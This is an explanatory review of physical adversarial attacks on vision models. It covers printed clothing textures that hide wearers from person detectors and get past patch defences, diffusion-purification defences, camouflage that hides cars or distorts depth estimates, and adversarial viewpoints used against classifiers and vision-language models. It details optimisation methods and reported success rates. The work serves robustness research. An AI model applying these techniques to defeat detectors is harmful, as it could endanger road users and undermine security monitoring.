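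The attacker needs both a larger patch and a pattern made for the defence. A large patch made without knowledge of FNC covers just as much of the person, but the defended detector still worked against it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of size to a larger patch giving the optimisation more scope. They kept every patch at 300 by 300 pixels, so the number of values to optimise never changed. But a patch that is only 60 pixels wide in the photograph can't show all that detail, and a wider one delivers more of its pattern to the detector.

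The area a pattern covers also matters when there is no defence. In simulated tests on YOLOv5, Wang and colleagues took patterns from earlier patch attacks and repeated them over all of a person's clothing. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 12.6% to 62.1% for AdvPatch, a patch from 2019, and from 41.2% to 94.6% for the more recent T-SEA.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that defences located larger patches more accurately but protected person detection from them less well. This is probably because removing a patch also removes whatever it covers. If a defence correctly marked and blanked out every pixel of an adversarial shirt and trousers, the detector would have to recognise a person from a head, two hands and a pair of shoes.

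### One texture for several defences

Carrying a board larger than one's body looks odd, so Zhang and colleagues used clothes instead. They used AdvCaT's 3D rendering method but left out its camouflage generator, so the optimiser could freely choose the colour of every pixel on the fabric, though they kept a total variation penalty.

They also added position jittering, because people have different shapes and a print never sits in quite the same place on two wearers. They optimised a texture 10% larger than needed in each direction, dressing the 3D model in a randomly placed crop of it at every step, and then printed the central crop.

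In simulation, a texture optimised on the undefended Faster R-CNN reduced the detector's AP to 0.03%. The same texture also worked against seven of the nine defences, although it was not designed for them. Jedi did best of the seven, with an AP of 5.32%. FNC had 7.59%, and only AT resisted strongly, with 62.65%. Separate textures optimised directly against AT and FNC reduced their APs to 5.97% and 0.91%.

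Those textures were specialised, however, and other defences could still partly resist each of them. FNC kept an AP of 22.30% and Jedi 24.18% against the texture optimised for AT, while AT kept 69.12% against the one optimised for FNC. The team therefore optimised a single texture on the undefended detector, the one with AT and the one with FNC at the same time. This texture reduced AP to 17.24% with Jedi, 11.08% with AT and less than 4% with every other defence. Seven of the nine defences were not used to optimise it, so its success against them is transfer.

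The same tests included clothes with a random texture. The undefended detector found people in these clothes well, with an AP of 88.52%, but adding SAC reduced this to 48.46%. SAC presumably mistook the harmless patterns for patches and removed parts of the people. A second detector, FCOS, gave similar results overall. With textures made for FCOS, the AP was no higher than 6.74% under any of the nine defences.

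### The printed clothes

The team printed four outfits: one optimised on the undefended detector, one on AT, one on FNC and one with the shared texture. Two people wore them and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack on a frame counted as successful if Faster R-CNN drew no "person" box that had a confidence above 0.5 and overlapped the true box by more than half. These are the success rates, so lower numbers mean a better defence:

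| Defence | Outfit for the undefended detector | Outfit for AT | Outfit for FNC | Shared outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
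| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| AT | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |

The shared outfit had an ASR of at least 64.84% against every defence. The table's rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the team tested each outfit on 128 frames, 64 per person. If so, the detector with AT found the wearer of the shared outfit in 45 frames, while the undefended detector found the wearer in 5.

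The detector has exactly the same rates with SAC or NAPGuard as it does with no defence, for all four outfits. Most likely, the two defences found nothing to remove in any frame, or nothing that affected detection. A fault in the set-up could also produce identical rates, but both defences did change the results slightly in simulation.

Both networks were trained on patches, which have an edge where they meet their surroundings. An outfit printed all over has no such edge on the person's body, which may be why they missed it. Training on more types of patch might help. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* retrained SAC on a collection with 94 types of patch, and AP against a type outside that collection rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. Against another outside type, designed for T-shirts, AP rose from 34.27% to 64.47%. It is unknown whether a retrained network would recognise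 a full outfit, and it would still have to avoid erasing the wearer.

The two feature-clipping methods had almost no effect on the shared outfit's success. Assuming 128 frames, the attack succeeded in 126 with FNC, 121 with APE and 123 with no defence. FNC helped much only against the outfit for AT. A texture that covers the whole body influences features at many locations, so an optimiser could plausibly spread the attack across them and keep each vector below the limit. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their patch-size experiment.

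Simulation was a poor guide to which defence would work on the printed clothes. LGS and IDBD looked useless in simulation, with APs of 0.87% and 1.72% against the texture made for the undefended detector, but they reduced the ASR of the printed version from 96.09% to 28.12% and 25.00%. Jedi had the highest AP of all the defences against the same texture in simulation, but four others did better on real cloth. Zhang and colleagues think Jedi benefits from the imperfect realism of the rendered images. The simulated and physical tests also used different scores, so some of the disagreement may come from how the team counted detections.

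A defence can also make the attack more successful. The outfit for FNC succeeded in 78.12% of frames with no defence and 96.88% with Jedi. LGS raised the success rate of the AT outfit by about 11 percentage points. The defences' masks probably removed parts of the image that the detector had been using to find the person.

AT provides the main evidence for these defences. An attacker who optimised an outfit on the ordinary detector, without knowing about AT, would have succeeded against AT in only 5.47% of frames, and the outfit for FNC succeeded in 7.81%. These low rates are surprising for a detector trained only on faint pixel noise, and they suggest that such training changes which patterns the detector responds to. AT didn't stop an attacker with access to the detector, however, as the outfit optimised for it had an ASR of 76.56%. The shared outfit apparently succeeded against AT because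 AT was among its targets, though its ASR was about 12 points lower than the specialised outfit's.

The team optimised directly against only two of the nine defences, AT and FNC, and tested the other seven with textures made for different detectors. An attacker who targeted LGS or IDBD specifically could probably exceed the rates in the table, so the results may overstate the robustness of those seven.

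### Angle, distance and other conditions

Most of the defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on to the camera, with less of the printed fabric in view. From directly in front, the shared outfit had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% against every defence. AT, which held the ASR to an average of 64.84% over the full turn, therefore performed much worse from the front.

When Zhang and colleagues averaged over all viewing angles, the attack weakened with distance against every defence except AT and Jedi. AT has trouble detecting small objects in general, so distant people are hard for it to detect even without an attack. In a separate test with the wearer facing towards or away from the camera, LGS and UDF improved markedly beyond 6 metres, while the undefended detector missed the wearer in 99.22% of frames on average. The ASR over all angles remained above 20% for every defence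 at every distance tested.

Only two people wore the outfit, both in their twenties and between 178 and 188 cm tall. Position jittering should help the print work on other bodies, but nobody shorter or heavier wore the clothes. The detectors were also fairly old. Faster R-CNN, the only one in the physical test, dates from 2015, and FCOS from 2019. Wang and colleagues' camouflage also fooled much newer detectors in simulation, including YOLOv13 and YOLO26, but those detectors had no defence.

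The evaluation counted a badly fitting box around the wearer as a missed detection, and therefore as a success for the attack. The same rule had inflated AdvTexture's success rate in simulation. Some of the successes may therefore be frames in which the detector detected a person but placed the box poorly.

The clothes also looked nothing like camouflage. Making AdvCaT look more natural weakened its attack, so a natural-looking outfit might well have been less effective against AT. It would probably have done no worse against the patch finders. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, SAC changed AP by less than 0.2 percentage points against two kinds of natural-looking patch, but raised it by 12 to 18 points against more conspicuous ones.

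### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

The nine defences did not include diffusion purification, which cleans an image by partly destroying it and generating it again. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the suspect image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

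Here $\epsilon$ is noise and $\alpha$ is the square of the image's weight in the mixture. The setting $t^*$ runs from 0 to 1, and raising it lowers $\alpha$ and adds more noise. A diffusion model trained on ordinary images then removes the noise in small steps. The noise should hide the attacker's small changes, and the model should fill in ordinary detail where they were.

The amount of noise is a compromise. If there is too little, the attack survives, and if there is too much, the model generates a clean picture of something else. Nie and colleagues argue that a good setting exists because adversarial changes are usually small and local, while the content that determines the label is spread over the whole image. They also prove a limit on how far the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ can be from the original $x$. With high probability,

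$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \lVert x_a - x \rVert + g(t^*)$$

where $g(t^*)$ stands for two terms that grow with the amount of noise. The first term on the right is the size of the attacker's change. For a shift of a few colour levels it is small, and the limit means something. For an adversarial outfit, it is the difference between a person in printed clothes and the same person in plain ones, which is so large that the limit allows the print to remain.

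Adversarial clothes are also difficult to purify because there is no clean original to recover, as there is in a digital attack. A photograph of someone in an adversarial shirt already shows the scene accurately, so a faithful reconstruction should include the shirt. To remove the pattern, the model would have to replace the shirt with one that nobody was wearing. It is even less likely to do so if the pattern resembles ordinary camouflage, which must be common in the training photographs.

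Even small patches defeat DiffPure. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested it on patched images at four noise settings. At 0.15 and 0.5 the patch remained, and at 0.7 and 0.9 the scene lost its structure. Without a defence, the Inception-v3 classifier labelled 0.0% of images correctly under one patch attack and 8.2% under another. DiffPure raised these figures to 10.5% and 15.2%, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 100% to 65.2%.

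Kang and colleagues used this failure to build a defence called DIFFender. At a noise setting of about 0.5, the diffusion model reconstructs most of the picture similarly each time, but its reconstructions of the patch vary. DIFFender compares reconstructions, masks the areas where they differ and repaints them with the diffusion model. Accuracy under the same two attacks rose to 88.3% and 71.9%. With printed stickers on real objects, it rose from 28.9% to 80.9% when the camera faced the object directly.

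DIFFender had an average AP of 56.23% in the detector benchmark, the lowest of nine defences. It also took about 12 seconds per image, far too long for live video. Since it repaints whatever it masks, it might well remove a person from the image after correctly identifying their clothes as adversarial.

### Why broad patterns may survive

A pattern's spatial frequency describes how quickly it changes across the image. Fine speckle has a high frequency, and a large brown area next to a large green one has a low frequency. The noise added in diffusion purification is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas photographs are strongest at low ones, so increasing the noise overwhelms fine detail first and broad shapes last. A clothing texture has to work from several metres away and after printing and folding, and designers also smooth it, so much of its effect probably comes from broad shapes.

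Some newer purifiers are designed to preserve broad shapes. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared clean and attacked images in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* and found that digital attacks do more damage at higher frequencies. At every step, their method, FreqPure, therefore copies the strength of the low frequencies from the attacked image into the reconstruction and keeps broad shapes close to their positions in that image. This preserves more of the real picture, but on an adversarial outfit it would also restore the broad parts of the pattern. Pei and colleagues designed FreqPure for digital changes and did not test it on clothes.

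In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested FreqPure on nine models that answer questions about images of driving, robotics and other physical tasks. It reduced the success rate of one digital attack from 48.1% to 42.4%. The models' error rate on unaltered images was already around a third, so FreqPure removed a fair part of the errors the attack had added. Against images altered with a diffusion model, the success rate fell only from 47.0% to 45.8%.

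There is more direct evidence about low frequencies, but it also comes from digital attacks. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute much of diffusion purification's good reputation to inaccurate gradients and flawed test procedures. They also prove that a gradient-based attack can make the diffusion model itself produce adversarial output. In a presentation of the work, Kassis reports that low-frequency attacks break this type of defence completely.

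By contrast, *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purification works against distortions from low to high frequencies. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, accept that low-frequency attacks can defeat the standard method and propose a stronger one. It combines reconstructions from several noise levels, taking the overall structure from the noisier ones and the detail from the others. They report better results than earlier purifiers under several adaptive attacks, but found that smoother or more widely spread distortions were harder to remove, and a clothing texture is both smooth and widely spread.

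Researchers also dispute how much of an attacker's changes diffusion purification removes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested it against an attacker who knows the random noise in advance, and concluded that it protects mainly because attackers can't normally predict that noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that purifiers rarely restore the model's original response and more often smooth or redirect the attacker's changes. If unpredictability is the main protection, physical attackers can respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which already averages over random poses and lighting and can average over random noise in the same way.

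These are all reasons to expect diffusion purification to fail on adversarial clothing, but no one appears to have published a test of it on a full-body texture in 2025 or 2026, either in simulation or on real cloth.

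## Adversarial paint on vehicles

A car is in one way easier to disguise than a person, because its body keeps its shape and one surface map fits it in every photograph. But its paint reflects the sky and the street, and an attacker can't print over the windows, wheels and lights, which also help a detector recognise it. Since 2018, researchers have designed patterns for the bodywork that are meant to hide a car from every side. They call these patterns adversarial camouflage, whether or not they look like ordinary camouflage.

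### Computing the pattern

The method attacks a detector using expectation over transformation (EOT), the technique used for the adversarial turtle, much as AdvCaT does with clothes. A program renders a 3D model of the car in street scenes, from random positions and in varied light, and changes the car's surface pattern to lower the detector's average confidence that the images show a car.

The optimiser works only with rendered images, so the pattern can come to depend on the renderer's mistakes. If the renderer omits a reflection that washes out half the door in sunlight, the most important part of the pattern may end up on that half. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* states that the renderer's realism largely sets the upper limit on an attack's performance. In its tests, several older attacks succeeded more often when they used a more realistic renderer.

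### Better renderers

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between two kinds of renderer. Physically based renderers produce realistic images by simulating how light bounces off materials, but they generally provide no usable gradients. Differentiable renderers provide gradients but simplify the lighting.

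The first attacks used realistic renderers and worked without true gradients. CAMOU (2018) trained a second neural network to predict how the detector would score each pattern, then optimised the pattern against those predictions. A 2020 attack used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best patterns from each round, but there were too many possible colourings for it to search well. Later attacks, such as FCA (2022), used differentiable renderers to colour the triangles of the car's mesh directly. DTA (2022) and ACTIVE (2023) trained a network to imitate the light and shade of a realistic renderer, which restored some of the realism lost with differentiable renderers.

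Liu and colleagues' own attack, PAV-Camou, uses both kinds of renderer in one picture. The differentiable one draws the patterned panels and the realistic one draws everything else, including the windows, wheels and street. A mask $P$, equal to 1 on the patterned panels and 0 elsewhere, joins the two pictures:

$$I = P \cdot I_{\text{diff}} + (1 - P) \cdot I_{\text{real}}$$

The realistic part never changes during the optimisation, so the attacker can render it in advance. The team also adjusted the car's surface map by hand so that flat prints would fit the curved panels with little stretching.

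The researchers put the printed pattern on a 1:20 model car and filmed it on a turntable. Faster R-CNN found the plain car in 81.8% of frames and the patterned one in 9.1%. It found the car in 50.0% of frames when the pattern had been optimised without the realistic renderer, and in 45.5% when it had been optimised without the adjusted surface map. The pattern was made for Faster R-CNN, and its effect on other detectors varied. YOLOv3 found the car in 1.1% of frames, while SSD, an older detector, found it in 70.5%.

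A version that imitates ordinary camouflage, built with AdvCaT's technique, did much worse on the model car, which Faster R-CNN detected in 64.8% of frames. In simulation, this version's attack success rate against the same detector was only 13 percentage points below the unrestricted pattern's, so simulation can evidently underestimate how much a natural look weakens an attack.

In PAV-Camou, the simpler renderer still draws the pattern, which is the most important part. Gaussian splatting is another option, since it builds a differentiable model from photographs of a real car. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) extend their 2025 attack PGA, which they describe as the first to use Gaussian splatting this way.

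PGA was flawed because it let a blob's colour vary with the viewing direction. During an attack, the optimiser could make a blob green from the front and brown from the left. The simulated pattern was then not 3D-consistent, and anyone printing it had to compromise between the views.

### Separating the paint from the light

R-PGA stores the surface and the light separately. The attacker photographs the car from many sides, with red stickers marking the areas that will carry the pattern, and a segmentation program cuts the car out of each photograph. The reconstruction then gives every blob four material properties: its own colour under neutral light (albedo), its roughness, how metallic it is, and the direction it faces. The light that reaches the camera from a point $x$ on the surface is

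$$L_o(\omega_o, x) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o, x)\, L_i(\omega_i, x)\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

For each incoming direction $\omega_i$, the renderer multiplies the light $L_i$ by the share $f_r$ that the material reflects towards the camera. The factor $\omega_i \cdot n$ reduces the contribution of light that strikes the surface at a shallow angle. The integral adds up the contributions from all directions.

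The attack changes only the albedo, which is part of the BRDF $f_r$ and doesn't depend on camera position, so the paint is the same from every view. The attacker can also render the same pattern under different lighting, such as noon and dusk.

A single photograph can't show whether a door is white in orange light or orange in white light, so the reconstruction needs many views to tell paint from light. Lou and colleagues found that the reconstruction collapsed when they tried to separate materials from light across the whole scene, because few photographs covered the edges. They therefore reconstruct only the car and use an image-generating model to repaint the background to match the new light. They trained that model on 21,600 pairs of pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, so R-PGA still relies partly on simulated data.

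### Searching for hard views

Averaging over all conditions lets the optimiser neglect a few difficult ones. Lou and colleagues compared three earlier attacks and found that they failed at similar angles, probably because the car's shape and its uncovered parts make it easy to recognise from there. R-PGA therefore keeps a table with a difficulty score $s_i$ for every combination $c_i$ of angle, distance and light. After each attempt, it updates the score with the latest loss $\mathcal{L}$, and it picks the next combination with probability $P(c_i)$:

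$$s_i \leftarrow \mu s_i + (1-\mu)\mathcal{L}, \qquad P(c_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Lou and colleagues set $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$ and suggest starting every score at a high value such as 10. If the loss is a confidence between 0 and 1, the first visit roughly halves that score. The program is then about a hundred times more likely to pick an unvisited combination than a visited one, so it tries nearly everything early on. After that, the preference is milder, and the program picks a view where the detector is 90% confident about 2.2 times as often as one where it is 10% confident.

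Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling amounts to minimising $\tau \log \sum_i e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}$, which is never below the worst single loss and exceeds it by at most $\tau \log M$ for $M$ combinations. The proof assumes that the table holds current losses, but it holds running averages. The bound is also loose, since the margin is 5.3 with 200 combinations, while a single confidence can't exceed 1. Their experiment without the table is better evidence that it helps. The average precision (AP) of six detectors was 9.7% without the table and 6.8% with the full method. Leaving out the relightable reconstruction had a larger effect, raising AP to 12.6%.

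### R-PGA's results

For the simulated test, Lou and colleagues optimised the pattern on YOLOv3 and rendered 4,320 pictures in CARLA, in six kinds of weather and at distances from 5 to 20 metres. The table shows AP scores, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column is the mean score across all six detectors, including two that are not in the table.

| Camouflage | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | PVT | Mean of six |
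|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 74.0% | 57.1% | 73.1% | 63.0% |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 19.3% | 37.5% | 14.6% | 41.6% | 25.5% |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 11.2% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| PGA (2025) | 3.2% | 30.2% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 15.7% |
| R-PGA | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 25.2% | 6.8% |

PGA had already hidden the car from YOLOv3 almost completely. R-PGA mainly improves transfer to other detectors, especially YOLOX. It transferred less well to two detectors trained on much broader data, lowering GLIP's AP from 93.9% to 67.5% and DINO's from 89.9% to 74.2%.

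For a fair comparison with older methods, the team built R-PGA's car model from CARLA pictures too, so the test does not measure the advantage of photographing a real car. YOLOv3 did poorly even on the unpainted car, probably because the pictures include darkness, fog and views from directly overhead.

The physical test used printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5, with about 1,200 photographs per method. The detector was again YOLOv3, so this was a white-box attack.

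| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| GCAC (2025) | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| ACTIVE | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| R-PGA | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% | 28.4% |

R-PGA was the most effective attack in every lighting condition, but its lead over ACTIVE, which is three years older, was only 4.4 percentage points. R-PGA's relighting is meant to keep the attack from weakening when the light changes, yet from normal to low light, AP rose by 17.9 points for R-PGA and 15.3 for ACTIVE. The physical test didn't include PGA, so it doesn't show how much the relighting improved on PGA outside the simulator.

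The methods also ranked differently on the model car than in simulation. ACTIVE was well behind RAUCA-E2E and GCAC in CARLA but ahead of both when printed and tested on the car.

The camera looked down at the model from 30° or 60° above the horizontal, at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres. For a full-size car, this is equivalent to a camera 5 to 12 metres away and about 2.4 to 10 metres above the car. The view is closer to that of a traffic camera on a pole than to that from another car.

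### A full-size car

Covering a real car is expensive, so most researchers have tested their patterns on models like these. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 saloon in matte plastic film printed with an adversarial pattern. To their knowledge, this was the first measured test of full-body camouflage on a real vehicle.

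The pattern came from an earlier attack on YOLOv3 and was made for a different car, so the team matched doors to doors and bonnet to bonnet, rescaled each piece and blended the seams. They used an image-enlarging network to add detail for full-size printing. They then took 394 photographs of the car before and after wrapping, from the ground and from a roof about two storeys up. The table gives the share of cars each detector missed, first plain and then camouflaged, and includes results for the simulation and a scale model.

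| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

The pattern still worked on the real car, but weakly. It made YOLOv5 miss the car in 13 more photographs per hundred, compared with 31 more in simulation. Its effect on RT-DETR, which had been the largest in simulation, nearly disappeared. The newer YOLO11 missed 7.4% of the camouflaged cars, up from 4.4%, while Faster R-CNN and SSD missed slightly fewer cars after the wrapping than before. AP fell for all six detectors, by at most 5.4 points.

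Results on the scale model did not reliably predict results on the real car. Against RT-DETR, the attack was about twelve times as strong on the scale model as on the real car. With the camouflage, YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often, but more than half of its boxes were wrong.

Di and colleagues blame the losses on moving the pattern between cars, enlarging it and printing it, as well as on changing daylight and the robustness of the detectors. The uncovered wheels, windows and lights also helped the detectors recognise the car. The first column of each pair suggests another cause, because YOLOv5 missed 29% of the plain cars in simulation but only 4% of the plain real ones. If a detector already struggles to recognise simulated cars, a weaker pattern is enough to hide them. The low AP for unpainted cars in R-PGA's simulated test raises the same concern.

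The test does not rule out better attacks. A pattern made with R-PGA's methods for the Peugeot itself and a newer detector would avoid several of these losses. The team also counted any box with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a detection. Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which makes a vehicle easier to hide.

Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret because Di and colleagues report no results for the plain car under the same conditions. In 200 photographs taken towards evening, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car only 7.6% of the time, and they conclude that dim light hides the pattern's fine detail. In 26 drone photographs, detectors labelled the camouflaged car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. They take this as a sign that the camouflage works especially well from above, but Liu and colleagues had found that a standard detector labels rendered cars seen from above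 as "cell phone", apparently because its training photographs contain few such views.

### Scoring one patch across a whole scene

Testing on real objects is slow, so a simulation that predicted the outcome would be useful. *AdvScene* builds one by reconstructing a real place with Gaussian splatting, attaching a finished patch to an object in it, and rendering the result from thousands of viewpoints. It covers flat patches on objects such as road signs and laptops, so its findings apply only indirectly to full-body camouflage.

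The researchers checked the method on seven real objects by printing each patch and matching every photograph with a rendering from the same position. The patches succeeded in 45.3% of the photographs and 46.0% of the renderings. The more common shortcut, which distorts a flat patch and pastes it into the picture, predicted 51.7%. Its error was much larger at close range and steep angles, where it predicted a 59.9% success rate but the patches succeeded in only 0.2% of the photographs and 0% of the renderings.

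The overall match is close partly because errors cancel out. The reconstruction overestimated the attack at longer distances, which matter most on a road. Beyond 3 metres and nearly face-on, it predicted a rate of 42.2%, but the real rate was 24.7%.

In another 87 reconstructed scenes, a patch usually worked near the viewpoint it was designed for and weakened as the camera moved away. Patches made without EOT had almost no effect from other viewpoints. Of the random changes EOT can include, shifts in angle, size and perspective helped most, while blur and camera noise alone barely helped. Penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns hardly changed where a patch worked. Larger patches were stronger but failed at similar distances and angles. In driving scenes, success also depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side and moving the camera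 one way turns the sign further from view.

### Making a car look farther away

Some driving systems estimate distance from a single camera image, and camouflage can attack that estimate instead of the detector. Zheng, Lin and colleagues, in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, introduced an attack called 3D2Fool, which minimises

$$L = \text{MSE}\big(D(x)^{-1} \odot m,\; 0\big)$$

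$D(x)$ is the estimated distance at each pixel, $m$ selects the pixels on the car, and MSE is the mean squared error. $1/D(x)$ approaches zero as the distance grows, so the attack pushes the car's estimated distance towards infinity until the car merges with the background in the depth estimate.

The pattern is a small square repeated over the whole body. During optimisation, the program randomly flips, rotates and crops the square, so the pattern doesn't depend on one car's surface map and also works on buses and pedestrians. The program also adds simulated rain, fog, shadow and glare. In CARLA, the Monodepth2 network's average error was 1.25 metres for a normal car, 3.07 metres for one painted in random colours and 12.75 metres for one with the pattern. Robustdepth, which was trained on simulated bad weather, was off by only 2.24 metres.

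On printed 1:24 model cars, Monodepth2's depth error was 10.2 metres outdoors and 10.7 metres indoors, compared with little more than a metre on plain ones. The network estimates depth on a scale it learned from full-size roads, so these figures aren't physical distances, but they do show that the pattern still works when printed.

### Detectors the attacker has never seen

An attacker rarely knows which detector a car or camera uses, so *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* optimises one pattern on four detectors at once. The researchers chose detectors whose gradients for the same picture differed, because similar detectors have similar weaknesses and adding a second one helps little. A fifth detector brought hardly any improvement because the first four already covered most of its gradients.

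Gradients from different detectors can also cancel out, for example when one pushes a spot on the door towards red and another pushes it towards green. The method divides the pattern into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Within each square, it makes the detectors' gradients equal in length and at right angles to one another, so that following one no longer undoes another. It then gives more weight to the detectors that are hardest to fool.

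In simulation, the pattern's success rate was 82.1% against convolutional networks (the older design, which includes most YOLO detectors) and 80.0% against transformers, all of which were not used to create it. Treating the whole pattern as a single square lowered these rates to 71.0% and 73.7%. A printed version on a 1:18 scale model vehicle reached 72.8% and 70.6%. In another simulated test, the researchers designed one pattern to attack a detector and a depth network together. It halved the detector's average precision and caused about seven times as much depth error as a pattern designed only for detectors.

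*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also reports transfer to unfamiliar detectors, using camouflage made by image-editing software. Its physical test projected the pattern onto small model vehicles, and Faster R-CNN's confidence clearly dropped. These results are an advance on patterns that fool only the detector they were made for. But both physical tests used small models, as R-PGA's did, and the Peugeot gives reason to expect weaker results on a real car.

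## Unaltered objects seen from adversarial viewpoints

An unusual angle alone can mislead a detector, as the cars labelled "cell phone" from above suggest. An attacker can exploit this by changing only the object's pose or the camera's position. This is the extreme case of a natural-looking attack, because the object itself is unaltered. A patch finder has no patch to detect, and a perfect purifier would return the same photograph. The object also passes any test of 3D consistency, as the printed turtle does.

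### Searching for a region of bad views

In 2022, Dong, Ruan and colleagues, in *ViewFool*, introduced a way to search for such viewpoints around a real object. The attacker photographs the object from about 100 positions and trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) on the pictures. A NeRF does the same job as Gaussian splatting, but with a neural network instead of blobs. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through the scene and adds up the colours at sample points along it:

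$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m} T_m \left(1 - e^{-\tau_m \delta_m}\right) c_m$$

Here $\delta_m$ is the distance to the next sample point, and the bracket is close to 1 where the ray hits something solid. $T_m$ is the share of light that nearer points let through.

Six numbers describe a viewpoint $v$: three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. ViewFool looks for a probability distribution $p(v)$ over viewpoints:

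$$\max_{p(v)} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p(v))$$

$R(v)$ is the rendered image, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. $H$ is the entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the best solution would put all the probability on the single worst viewpoint, because the average loss can't exceed the maximum loss.

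A region of viewpoints that fool the classifier is more useful to an attacker than a single one, because nobody can place a camera at exactly the computed spot. It also guards against errors in the NeRF, since a rendering flaw might fool the classifier at one viewpoint but is unlikely to do so across a region. Dong and colleagues add that a spread-out search finds more of the model's weaknesses and is less likely to get stuck on a poor solution, which helps transfer.

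Rendering is differentiable, but computing gradients through one 400 by 400 pixel image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool instead samples 50 viewpoints at each step and shifts the sampling distribution towards those with a high loss. The attack is black-box because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

The team tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic 3D models. The table shows how often two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, gave a wrong label:

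| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Drawn from the region ViewFool found | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Centre of the region, drawn by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the region, using the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

Without the entropy term, the percentages in the last row fell to 87% and 77%, so searching for a region of viewpoints helped the attack transfer from the NeRF to the original object.

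The researchers then filmed eight real objects from near the adversarial viewpoints they had computed. ResNet-50 mislabelled a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and one of two model warplanes in all 100 frames. It mislabelled the other warplane, a pineapple and a French loaf in 81 to 99 frames each. It labelled the orange correctly in every frame, presumably because an orange looks much the same from all sides.

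ImageNet-V is a public test set of 10,000 of these adversarial views. Of 40 classifiers tested, most got 70% to 80% of ordinary views right, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Adversarial training against pixel noise didn't help much.

### New poses from one photograph

ViewFool needs many photographs of the object. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, need only one. Their method, AdvDreamer, targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them in words. It works in four steps:

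1. A segmentation program cuts out the object, and a diffusion model fills the hole in the background.
2. A reconstruction network estimates the object's 3D shape, including the sides the photograph doesn't show.
3. The program rotates, moves and resizes the object.
4. Another diffusion model puts the object back into the scene with suitable shadows.

Many vision-language models contain an image encoder trained together with a text encoder, so that a picture and its description produce similar lists of numbers. AdvDreamer compares the new picture $X'$ with the phrase "a photo of a ..." for every label in a list, which gives a similarity $s_i$ for each. Its loss is

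$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

where $t$ is the correct label. Raising $L$ makes the picture resemble the wrong descriptions more than the right one. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a particular question, and it can transfer to models whose encoders the attacker can't access.

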